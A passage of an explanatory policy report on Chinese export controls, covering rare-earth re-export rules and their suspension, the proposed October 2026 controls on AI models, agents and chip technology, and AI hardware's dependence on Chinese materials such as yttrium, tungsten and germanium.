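MOFCOM would know a good deal about the first foreign buyer. The ministry approves the original export, and the Chinese exporter has to declare the final destination to customs and supply an end-user statement. Few companies outside China make magnets with dysprosium or terbium, so MOFCOM could watch them individually. Suppose one of them buys 1,000 kilograms of Chinese dysprosium for magnets that are 4% dysprosium by weight. It can make at most 25,000 kilograms of magnets. If its export applications cover only 15,000 kilograms, MOFCOM can ask what happened to the other 10,000.

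The company might answer that it sold the magnets at home. MOFCOM would have trouble checking, because a domestic sale may need no licence and the declaration goes to the buyer, not to the ministry. After another sale or two, the magnets are in motors, the motors are in machines, and thousands of companies are involved. Nobody can tell by looking at a motor where its dysprosium came from, and foreign customs services have no duty to ask. If one company leaves out the declaration, deliberately or not, every later buyer can be left without the information.

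CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* expects strict enforcement, citing slow licensing and harsher customs penalties in 2025. But those measures apply to exporters in China, where the authorities can search an office or stop a container, so they are weak evidence of what MOFCOM could do to a motor maker in Malaysia.

China's best means of pressure abroad is the threat to cut off supply. It made this threat in 2025 when it warned Korean transformer makers not to supply the American military. Korean makers of batteries, displays, electric vehicles, aircraft parts and medical devices received similar letters, according to South Korean media reports relayed by Geopolitechs. A company that cannot replace its Chinese dysprosium may obey such a letter even if it is unlikely to be caught disobeying. A company that has found another supplier has much less to lose, unless it sells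 to China or has staff there.

Full enforcement would also have created a lot of work for MOFCOM. That September, many European companies were still waiting for licences under the April rule, and Notice 61 would have extended licensing to trade among foreign companies worldwide. It seems more likely that the ministry would have enforced the rule selectively, against military suppliers or companies from countries in dispute with Beijing. The rule would still have been useful to Beijing, since no exporter could be sure of escaping enforcement.

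### Suspension until 10 January 2027

China suspended Notice 61 on 7 November 2025 in a joint announcement by MOFCOM and the customs administration (ChemRadar, *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce*, 2025). The suspension was part of a wider deal with Washington, reached after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. It covered all six notices and was to last until 10 November 2026.

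Most of the package has never taken effect. China suspended it one day before Notices 55 to 58 were due to start, and more than three weeks before the start date of the rules for foreign-made goods. Only Notice 62 and the rule on reselling Chinese goods were ever in force, for about four weeks. There is therefore no record of how MOFCOM would handle an application for a foreign-made motor, and the JETRO briefing found no implementing rules.

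On 9 November 2026, MOFCOM extended the suspension from 11 November to 10 January 2027. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists the same six notices. According to AsiaOne, the ministry gave no further details, but the extension came with a broader suspension of tariffs and trade countermeasures while the two governments negotiated a longer-lasting deal. On 1 December, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reported no change to the 10 January end date.

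Some Chinese rules still apply to foreign resellers despite the suspension. The December 2024 ban on supplying the American military, which also binds companies in third countries, is still in force, according to Pillsbury's *Summary Table 1*.

If MOFCOM lets the suspension lapse, foreign manufacturers may get no time to prepare. The original transition period ended on 1 December 2025, so the rules for foreign-made goods could apply from 11 January 2027 unless the ministry sets a new date.

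## Which AI technologies does China restrict, and how?

Since 2020, companies have needed a licence to export recommendation algorithms and some speech technology from China. In October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of 23 more AI technologies, including the largest models, advanced agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), AI chip designs and the know-how behind large computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online. The draft covers transfers of the technology itself, for example when a company installs a model on a foreign customer's servers or sells itself to a foreign buyer.

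### The 2020 listing and TikTok

On 14 August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the video app's American business. Two weeks later, China's commerce and science ministries revised the technology catalogue for the first time since 2008. New entries included personalised recommendation based on data analysis and AI interface technologies such as speech recognition. The recommendation entry names no company, but it describes what makes TikTok valuable, namely methods for learning users' tastes from large amounts of data, matching those tastes to content, and doing the calculations in real time.

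Both entries went into the restricted part of the catalogue. According to MOFCOM's explanation, relayed by Geopolitechs, exporters may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and only have to register the contract for anything else. A transfer through investment or a joint project counts as an export, like a sale.

A seller must go through two stages to license a restricted technology for export. It first applies for a letter of intent, which the authorities should decide on within 30 working days. Until it has the letter, it may not begin substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which should take up to 15 working days. The contract has no legal effect until the licence is issued. ByteDance was already talking to Microsoft and Oracle when the new entries appeared, and it said it would comply.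 Any sale that included the algorithm now needed approval from Beijing as well as Washington.

No sale followed, and American courts blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. But in April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of the app in the United States or lose access to American app stores. A deal was close in April 2025, when Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs. Trump later said that China had backed out because of the tariffs and would have approved the deal within minutes if he had cut them.

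The two governments reached a framework agreement in Madrid in September 2025. Chinese officials said afterwards that it included licensing the algorithm, and that Beijing would review the technology export under Chinese law. The joint venture that now runs American TikTok began work in January 2026 on these terms:

- **Ownership.** Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the 20% limit in the American law, and other investors hold the rest.
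- **The algorithm.** ByteDance still owns it and licenses it to the joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data. Oracle hosts it on servers in the United States.
- **The business.** ByteDance keeps TikTok's American advertising and online shopping.

Neither the algorithm licence nor any export licence from MOFCOM is public, so outsiders can't tell whether Beijing attached conditions. The 2020 listing's effect on the outcome is also unclear, because ByteDance had its own reasons for keeping the algorithm. The listing gave Beijing a legal right to refuse, and Trump's account suggests that Beijing used this right to delay the deal until the wider trade talks had progressed. The American law bars the new owners from cooperating with ByteDance on a recommendation algorithm. Trump declared that the joint venture met the law's requirements, but a licence from ByteDance is hard to reconcile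 with that ban.

### The catalogue revisions of 2023 and 2025

In the next revision, in December 2023, the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, deleting 34, adding four and changing 37 (Duan et al., 2024). They kept the entry on recommendation algorithms. Duan and colleagues, of the law firm Han Kun, consider the revision good news for internet and AI companies that want to expand abroad, because the ministries also narrowed some entries on newer technologies after hearing from industry.

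The July 2025 revision barely changed the restrictions on AI. It added one item, removed three and changed one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The added item was technology for making battery cathodes. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* describes the new battery controls as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in these technologies.

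Until late 2026, the catalogue restricted software that recommends videos but had no entry specifically for large language models or agents, the kind of AI that governments worry about most.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Beijing intervened in the sale of Manus without needing such an entry. A start-up founded in China released Manus, an AI agent, in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. MOFCOM said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment.

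China later ordered the parties to unwind the purchase, according to GMT Eight's *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line* (2026). China's outbound investment rules followed soon after. GMT Eight concludes that Beijing now wants to keep AI technology and talent, as well as capital, within its regulatory reach.

ByteDance's technology was on the list before the company agreed to sell anything, so everyone knew that Beijing had a veto. In the Manus case, Beijing ordered the deal reversed after it was finished. The founders had already left China and could reasonably have believed that a Singaporean company was free to sell itself to an American one. Reversing a finished deal also works less well than requiring a licence beforehand, because the buyer's engineers will remember any code they have read even if the buyer returns the shares.

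### What the October 2026 draft would control

On 16 October 2026, the two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives most of the technical criteria from the draft's annex. The other entries below come from MOFCOM's published answers to reporters' questions, Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026), Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

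| Technology | Proposed category | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced models | Restricted | At least 10^26 operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten |
| Models trained on "important data" | Restricted | Any size |
| Models trained on "core data" | Prohibited | Use of the data in training |
| Advanced agents | Restricted | Tasks split into at least 20 steps, at least 60 agents at once, at least 200 tools |
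| Agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited | Intended use |
| AI chip design and advanced packaging | Restricted | 14 nm or below for chip design |
| 3D flash memory design | Restricted | |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator cards |
| Generating and mutating malicious code with AI | Prohibited | |
| Finding software vulnerabilities with AI | Restricted | |

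The three tests for the most advanced models would catch different things. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and operations are the calculations that the training takes. A common rule of thumb connects the two:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use for each token × tokens of training data

Many large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a short piece of text), which reduces the computation needed to train them. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the draft's compute limit. A model with twice as many parameters, twice as many in use and twice as much training data would reach the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters at only about 12% of the compute limit. The parameter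 limit would therefore apply to models like these long before the compute limit.

A company could deliberately keep its model below 2 trillion parameters, but the ranking test would still cover it if it placed in the top ten. The annex defines the top ten by mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, so a model's status could change during contract negotiations because competitors had released better ones. Rankings also disagree with one another, and a developer that wanted to avoid the test would have a reason not to submit its model for evaluation.

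American rules have also used the 10^26 figure. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights (the full set of trained parameters) of closed models above that limit, but exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

The data tests may be the hardest for companies to apply. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, core data is data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a broader, less sensitive class that regulators define for their own sectors. A developer that trains a model on hospital records or maps would have to know how the authorities classify each dataset, because the classification could determine whether it is ever allowed to export the model.

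The scope of the agent entry depends on whether a system must meet all three of its numerical thresholds or only one. Requiring all three would limit the entry to large systems with dozens of agents working at the same time. If one is enough, the entry would also cover a single agent with access to 200 tools.

### Exemptions and automatic licences

The draft is looser than these criteria suggest, because it doesn't cover several common ways of doing business. It excludes technology already in the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper, as well as products made with the listed AI technologies. According to MOFCOM, a company does not make a controlled export of a restricted model when it uses the model to serve foreigners through an API (a connection that lets one program call on another over the internet), a website, an app or online software, or when it installs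 a lightweight version on a user's own device.

For other exports, MOFCOM promises automatic licences, which in its words would mean that companies could basically export as soon as they filed. These exports include:

- new open-source releases;
- technology for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves abroad;
- chip designs that Chinese companies send to foreign factories for manufacture;
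- joint research that uses foreign resources;
- work on international standards.

MOFCOM also offers extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. That would give countries a modest reason to join.

The October draft drops two restrictions that officials had earlier discussed with companies. In July 2026, officials asked companies whether China should stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. They also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).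 MOFCOM says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, and these two changes suggest that the companies had some influence.

The Chinese draft does not cut people off from AI services, so it is milder on model access than a measure the US took that summer. Chan reports that in June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later lifted the restriction.

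MOFCOM's assurance about APIs and apps refers only to restricted models, so it leaves open whether a company could offer foreigners a model trained on core data through an API. The prohibited entry, in Token Runner's translation, concerns models trained on such data "and then offered as a service".

### Registration, and whether the list is final

Part of the policy is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology in the draft, including exports already under way on that date. Registration covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes to foreign control, and MOFCOM can require it in any other case by notifying the company. Companies must state the recipient, destination country, intended use and value of the deal on the form. They have to judge for themselves whether the draft covers their technology.

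Some coverage blurred the difference between registering and obtaining a licence. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Neither company could have obtained a new licence, because the draft's licence requirements were not yet in force. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) also notes that people outside China could use DeepSeek's models long before this. The episode is mainly informative about the speed of registration, which both companies completed within a week of the announcement.

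The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Token Runner checked MOFCOM's website on 28 October and found no amended draft or final list. The ministries took about a year to finalise the draft they published at the end of 2022, and about six months to complete the 2025 revision. At that pace, the AI entries would become final between April and October 2027. Until then, companies must register but do not need a licence under the new entries.

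### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its trained parameters, or weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open model in the world, according to People's Daily Online. It is well over the draft's limit, but its weights were public before the draft appeared, so the controls don't cover them. A company in Brazil, for example, can keep downloading and adapting them.

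If Kimi K3's successor were still private when the list took effect, Moonshot would need a licence to publish it, though an automatic one. Once the weights were online, they would count as public and need no further permission, so Beijing could stop an open release only before it happened.

If MOFCOM keeps its promise, automatic licensing will require little more than some paperwork from developers. But it would also let officials delay a company by slowing down its licence, which MOFCOM could do without changing the rule, as it has done with rare earths. Developers also cannot release a model that falls into a prohibited category, even if they usually release their models openly.

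The draft appeared while Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was publicly releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anyone could download such a model, remove its safeguards and use it for hacking. A ban on exporting malicious-code technology would not prevent this unless the authorities classified the model itself as such technology before its release.

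### A model hosted abroad

Suppose Alibaba has a model in the world's top ten and a bank in Malaysia wants to use it. Under the draft, the rules for the deal would depend mainly on where the weights are and who controls the servers.

| How the bank gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It sends its questions to Alibaba's servers in China | Not controlled |
| It uses a lightweight version on its staff's laptops | Not controlled |
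| Alibaba runs the model on its own cloud in Singapore | Controlled, but an automatic licence is possible |
| Alibaba installs the model on the bank's servers | Controlled, with an ordinary licence |
| The bank downloads weights that are already public | Not controlled |

MOFCOM says it mainly considers whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. It says it treats a company's own cloud more leniently because the risk is lower, since foreign customers who use a model there never hold its weights.

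The ordinary licence affects the customers who care most about keeping their data in-house, such as banks, hospitals and governments. They often want to run a model on their own machines so that no foreign company sees their documents. If Alibaba had to wait for a letter of intent before negotiating, they might choose an open-weight model or an American supplier.

Leaving APIs open also lets foreign developers imitate a model through distillation, in which they put millions of questions to the model and train their own on the answers. The new model is usually weaker than the original, and companies' terms of service often forbid distillation, but the technique transfers some of the know-how without any weights leaving China.

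### A start-up that moves abroad

Consider a start-up in Hangzhou whose agent software is on the draft list. Its founders want to move to Singapore and later sell the company to an American buyer. They would probably reach the registration rule several times:

1. The Chinese company licenses its code to a new company in Singapore. This is a licence for use abroad.
2. It transfers the copyright and patents to the Singaporean company, which is a transfer of ownership.
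3. If some of the technology is still in China when the American buyer takes over, its controller changes from a domestic to a foreign one.

Each step needs only registration for now, but would need a licence once the list is final. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), says the requirement goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals. Many Chinese start-ups place a holding company in the Cayman Islands above the Chinese business before they take foreign investment. Adding that holding company could also count as a change of controller, depending on how MOFCOM interprets control.

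If the founders left before writing any of the code, there would be little technology in China to export, so the catalogue would restrict them much less. The controls therefore give ambitious founders a reason to leave earlier, though the outbound investment rules and the new exit bans may discourage them from leaving. After the Manus order, a foreign buyer also has to consider that China may object to a deal even if the company has already moved.

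### The official reasons and other readings

MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Its main stated concern about AI is misuse by criminals or other non-state groups, who could use AI-written malicious code to attack infrastructure or defence systems. It also says it wants to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) repeats this reasoning and the ministry's point that other major economies also control such technologies.

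State media also say the restrictions are meant to stop the loss of core technology. In Global Times, the trade scholar Cui Fan accuses some countries of restricting China's research while forcing China to transfer technology. He says the catalogue can keep advanced Chinese technologies from being "cherry-picked".

Analysts outside China see the move as more political. Wendy Cutler, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told The National that it showed how fragile the truce between the US and China was, and warned that Washington might retaliate. Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that it could be a response to Western governments' sovereignty requirements for AI, robotics and telecommunications. Leonhard Xu, of the consultancy Sinolytics, was more cautious, noting that an export control is usually not a ban.

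The misuse argument fits the entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities well, but it explains the model criteria less well. A hacker can misuse a model through an API or after downloading it, yet the draft does not restrict API access and promises quick approval for downloadable models. A drafter mainly worried about misuse would probably have looked at what foreign users could do with a model rather than whether it had 2 trillion parameters.

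The wish to protect core technology explains more of the draft. An API gives customers the model's answers but keeps the weights in China, whereas installing the model on a customer's servers hands over the weights. But it doesn't explain the automatic licences for open releases, which make the weights available to everyone. Most likely, Beijing has several aims and has not had to choose between them. It wants Chinese models to win users abroad, but it also wants advance notice of important transfers, which registration provides, and the power to stop a particular one, which the final list would provide.

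### Why AI technology gives China less leverage than minerals

If China stopped selling gallium, a German wafer maker would use up its stock and eventually have to stop production. But a German company that already runs Kimi K3 on its own servers could keep using it for as long as it liked, because China could not take back the copy. China could withhold the next version, which would matter more as Kimi K3 aged.

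Customers who use a Chinese model through an API are more exposed, because the supplier could cut them off within hours. But they could usually switch to another model within days or weeks, while a new refinery takes years to build. China doesn't have a near-monopoly in AI as it does in gallium. American companies have the leading models, and AsiaOne attributes Chinese developers' gains abroad to low prices and improving capabilities. If Beijing withheld Chinese models, many users would pay more for an American one or stay with an older Chinese one. The huge gap between Chinese and foreign yttrium prices would be hard to reproduce for models that people can download for free.

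China holds about 60% of the world's AI patents, according to Global Times. That share is weak evidence of leverage, because patent applications must describe inventions publicly and China doesn't control exports of information that anyone can read. A patent can still stop competitors from using a method in the countries where it applies.

Withholding AI would also cost China more. Beijing gave up little income when it restricted gallium, but Chinese AI companies compete for customers worldwide, and any they turned away would probably go to a competitor and might not come back. This may be why the draft leaves open the most common ways of selling AI abroad.

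Technology controls are stronger when a buyer needs a particular technology or company. Oracle and its partners could not be sure of keeping TikTok's users if they replaced its algorithm with another company's, so Beijing's consent was valuable to them. Meta's deal for Manus is a similar case. China can block or delay individual transactions like these, but this doesn't stop other American companies from building their own recommendation systems or agents.

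The controls are also stronger for industrial processes that China does best, such as processing rare earths or making solar cells and battery cathodes. Written instructions are rarely enough to copy these processes, because a new plant also needs equipment and experienced engineers. A foreign company that cannot get the process may remain dependent on the Chinese product.

The chip entries are further from that position. Chinese companies can design advanced AI chips but struggle to manufacture them, because American-led controls limit their access to foreign factories and the machines China can buy for its own. A strict ban on sending designs abroad would hurt Chinese chip designers first, which probably explains why the draft offers them automatic licences for foreign manufacturing.

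## How much does AI hardware depend on Chinese materials?

A finished AI processor contains very little material that China controls. The factories that make it depend on China much more, because their machines need rare-earth magnets, yttrium coatings, germanium lenses and a constant supply of a gas that contains tungsten. Data centres need Chinese materials for optical links, hard drives and fans. Chipmakers buy most of these inputs from Japanese and European companies, which get the raw material from China. By late 2026 some of those suppliers were running out, but there was little sign of chip factories cutting output.

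### Inside the chip factory

Chipmaking machines use strong magnets to move parts quickly and very precisely. After MOFCOM issued Notice 61 in October 2025, a person familiar with ASML said the rule might delay the company's shipments by weeks (Afanasieva, Wu and Eastland, 2025, *The world's chip supply chain is bracing for fallout*). ASML's finance chief was less worried, because the company's machines take so long to build that it keeps materials in hand for "the next couple of months" (Tom's Hardware, *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*). Other machine builders had trouble earlier, under the April rule. In June 2025, the chairman of Germany's machine builders' association said rare earths were no longer reaching its members (van Gerven, 2025, *Dutch industry feels the pinch of China's rare earth export controls*).

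A shortage of rare-earth magnets would mainly slow repairs and new factories, because machines already running contain their magnets. Magnets without rare earths exist, but they are weaker. A motor that used them would have to be larger and heavier to do the same work, and designers would have to make room for it in the machine.

Yttrium is a more immediate problem because it is used in coatings that wear out. These coatings protect chipmaking machines from plasma, the electrically charged gas that etches circuits. Wang explains that particles from eroded parts can fall on the wafer and spoil chips. Aluminium oxide can also protect the machines, but it erodes faster. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that the United States received only 17 tons of yttrium from China in the eight months after the April 2025 rule, down from 333 tons in the eight months before it.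 In Europe, yttrium cost $1,087 a kilogram in September 2026, 174 times its price at the end of 2024 (Wu 2026, *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*).

Germanium for lasers is in short supply. Carbon dioxide lasers cut wafers, drill holes that carry signals through chip substrates, and power the light source in EUV machines. Most lenses in these lasers contain germanium, and many of the lenses come from Japan. In *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean laser maker says its Japanese supplier could not get enough germanium to keep up production. Waiting times for the optical parts have reportedly risen from about a year at most to three to four years, which has disrupted production of laser machines. Kwon does not report any delay to EUV machines. Some manufacturers may be able to switch to zinc selenide, which also transmits this kind of laser light.

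Chipmakers use a gas, tungsten hexafluoride, to lay down the microscopic metal connections inside advanced processors, and it is important for flash memory too. MOFCOM began requiring licences for tungsten exports in February 2025 in response to new American tariffs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the gas cost about $251 a kilogram, three times as much as a year earlier. Two large Japanese producers were planning to stop making it in July because their stocks were running down, and had warned Samsung. Ma wrote before July, so the article doesn't show whether they stopped.

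China's controls are one cause of the high price of tungsten hexafluoride (WF6). *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (Liang, 2026) also cites rising demand from makers of AI chips and flash memory. But Japan's tungsten imports from China in April 2026 were half the 2025 monthly average, and tungsten powder makes up more than 60% of the cost of producing the gas. Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some chip connections, though China began requiring export licences for some molybdenum products on the same day as for tungsten.

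The world produces only a few tens of tons of scandium a year. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in The Nation Thailand's *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* (2026) that American chipmakers need it for components in nearly every 5G phone and base station. Chip companies also use scandium in advanced packaging, but the warnings so far have been about radio chips. A long scandium shortage would therefore probably hurt phone makers before makers of AI processors.

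### Inside the data centre

Processors in a large data centre exchange data through optical links, and many of the lasers in these links are built on indium phosphide wafers. China has required licences to export indium phosphide since February 2025. AXT, a Californian company, makes the wafers in China. Its quarterly sales of these wafers rose from $3.6 million to $30.7 million in the year to mid-2026, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Today. Some of that growth came from laser makers inside China. But in an earlier Semiconductor Today report, AXT's chief executive said several of the largest American cloud companies use its material.

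AXT had to wait until June 2025 for its first permits to export indium phosphide, and licensing was still holding back its gallium arsenide sales in early 2026. AI companies would still need indium phosphide if they switched to silicon photonics, a newer technology that builds much of the optical link in silicon, because silicon does not make a good laser. AXT's chief executive named silicon photonics as one of the main sources of demand for indium phosphide.

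Optical fibre also contains germanium. China has slowed exports of germanium and quartz to Taiwan, which threatens optical suppliers there, according to Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication*.

Gallium nitride can make server power supplies smaller and more efficient. Ordinary silicon also works but wastes more electricity as heat, so a gallium nitride shortage would probably make data centres more expensive to run without stopping anyone from building them.

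Hard drives and cooling fans contain the largest quantities of Chinese materials by weight. A hard drive uses magnets to spin its disks and to move the arm that reads them, and these magnets often contain heavy rare earths, as James notes in *Taiwan says its chip fabs are safe from China's rare-earth crackdown*. China exported 57,000 tons of rare-earth magnets in 2025, enough for 6,700 AI data centres or 20 million electric cars, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* (2026). That is about 8.5 tons for each data centre, as much as in 3,000 electric cars. The figure depends heavily on the size of the data centre, but it shows that AI's share of magnet demand is small. At that rate, even a thousand new AI data centres in one year would need only about 15% of China's magnet exports.

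Fans can use weaker, rare-earth-free magnets if there is room for a larger motor. Operators can also replace hard drives with flash storage, which has no moving parts. But flash costs more for the same capacity, and its manufacturers need tungsten hexafluoride.

Public data on the quantities of material used is much weaker for chip factories than for magnets. Detailed estimates of how chipmakers use rare earths are sold commercially, for example in TechInsights' *Rare Earths Market Report*. Some companies don't know their own exposure. In October 2025, an American chip company was still trying to identify which of its products contained Chinese rare earths, according to Afanasieva and colleagues.

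### Dependence through Japan and Europe

Very few chipmakers import Chinese minerals themselves. The material usually passes through at least one other company first:

| Input | Who needs the Chinese material | Who sells to the chip or data-centre industry |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets in lithography machines | Magnet and motor makers | ASML, in the Netherlands |
| Yttrium coatings | Powder makers such as Mitsui Kinzoku, in Japan | Makers of etching machines and their parts |
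| Germanium laser lenses | Optics makers in Japan | Laser-machine makers, for example in South Korea |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Gas producers in Japan | The same producers |
| Gallium nitride wafers | Wafer makers in Japan | Makers of power chips |
| Indium phosphide wafers | AXT, at its plants in China | Makers of lasers and optical links |

China's restrictions on Japan can therefore affect factories in countries that have no part in the dispute but rely on Japanese suppliers. Korean companies, for example, can still import gallium from China if they get a licence, but Kwon reports that gallium nitride wafers processed in Japan are hard to get.

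Indirect dependence on China also makes official reassurances less informative. Taiwan said in October 2025 that it gets its rare earths mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan. That protects its chipmakers if MOFCOM refuses to license direct exports to Taiwan, but many suppliers in those places still need Chinese material. In the first half of 2026, for example, Japan imported only 13 tons of dysprosium, about a fifth as much as two years earlier, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026).

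Raw materials are generally harder to get from China than finished goods. China's exports of heavy rare-earth oxides fell over 2025 as a whole, especially to Japan and the United States, while its magnet exports hardly fell. Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as part of a Chinese strategy to encourage exports of finished products such as magnets, so that more of the profit and processing stays in China. A fan maker that buys finished Chinese magnets may therefore have less trouble than a Japanese company that needs yttrium oxide to make its own coating powder. If so, chip factories are more exposed than data centres, even though data centres contain far more rare earths by weight.

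### The IEA's estimate of $6.5 trillion at risk

The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is almost 10% of those countries' combined GDP. It covered 24 kinds of product and calculated the total in three steps:

1. Estimate how much rare-earth magnet material goes into each kind of product outside China.
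2. Divide by the amount in a single product to get the number of products that need magnets.
3. Multiply by the product's price.

The third step explains why the total is so large. Suppose servers outside China use 100 tons of magnets a year and each server contains 0.1 kilograms. That makes a million servers. If each costs $50,000, the production at risk is $50 billion. At $100 a kilogram, the magnets themselves would cost only $10 million. (These numbers are invented.)

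The output at risk is much larger than the output that would probably be lost. The calculation assumes no licences, but MOFCOM began granting them within weeks of the April 2025 rule. It also does not account for companies using up stocks or switching to other magnets. If some magnets were still available, manufacturers would probably use them in the products that earn the most per kilogram of magnet, so server output would fall less than loudspeaker output. The US Geological Survey's model of a gallium cut-off allows for stocks and higher prices, which is one reason its estimated losses are so much smaller.

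The estimate also seems to rest on too broad a reading of Notice 61. It includes neodymium and samarium-cobalt magnets in general, but the notice leaves out plain neodymium magnets and may not cover finished products such as cars or laptops. The comparison with GDP is loose too, because GDP measures the value companies add, not their total sales.

Data centres account for about $350 billion of the $6.5 trillion in production at risk, or a little over 5%. Cars account for more than $3 trillion. AI's share is smaller than that of data centres, because the $350 billion includes servers not used for AI. In the United States, however, data-centre servers make up 15% of the production at risk. That is at least $225 billion, or well over half of the total for data centres outside China.

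In other respects the estimate may be too low for AI. The IEA notes that it leaves out services that run on the servers, including AI services and cloud computing. The 24 products also don't include chipmaking machines. Because the method looks only at magnets, if a chip factory had to close because it couldn't get yttrium or tungsten, none of the lost production would be in the $6.5 trillion. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to which industries use magnets, but is of little use for the materials that chip factories seem most likely to run out of.

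### How long stocks would last

Companies rarely publish their stocks of individual materials, and their public statements are vague:

| Company or country | Material | What is known about stocks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, October 2025 | Rare-earth parts | Enough for "the next couple of months" | Tom's Hardware |
| American chipmakers, February 2026 | Scandium | Months, not years, by Patel's estimate | The Nation Thailand |
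| Two Japanese gas producers, June 2026 | Tungsten | Low enough that they planned to stop production | Ma |
| Kioxia, November 2026 | Rare earths | Production unaffected, but long controls could exhaust them | Wu |
| A Japanese lens maker, December 2026 | Germanium | About a year's supply in early 2026, now almost gone | Kwon |

Naumova (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, writes that the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Japan's yttrium would last only a few months. Japan's economy minister denied this. Outsiders can't check who is right because, as Wang points out, Japan keeps the size of its rare-metal stockpile secret.

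These statements suggest that if China stopped exporting all the controlled materials to every country, the first serious shortages in chipmaking would appear within a few months and many suppliers would be in trouble within a year. This estimate is rough because most of the statements concern suppliers, and a large chipmaker may hold months of spare parts and chemicals.

Japan's experience with yttrium suggests that the pessimistic figures may be too low. China effectively blocked yttrium exports to Japan in November 2025, according to Naumova, and Japan's imports from all countries fell by about 70% in the first nine months of 2026. Yet Kioxia was still producing normally about a year after the block began. Japanese companies apparently had more in stock than outsiders assumed, or found ways to use less. But they were still importing about 30% of the usual amount, which they could not do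 if China cut off everyone and the material outside China ran out.

The shortages would arrive at different times. Factories use tungsten hexafluoride continuously, so they would run short of it first unless they had large reserves. Coated parts last longer, and a lithography machine could run for years on the magnets it already has. Delays to new machines would take even longer to affect chip production, because a machine that ships late mainly delays a future factory. ASML's finance chief expressed a similar concern to Reuters, saying that the company had inventory and alternatives but that it was important for trade to continue without such limits over the next three years (*ASML CFO says decline in China sales not linked with previous stockpiling*, 2025).

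### Could chipmakers simply outbid other buyers?

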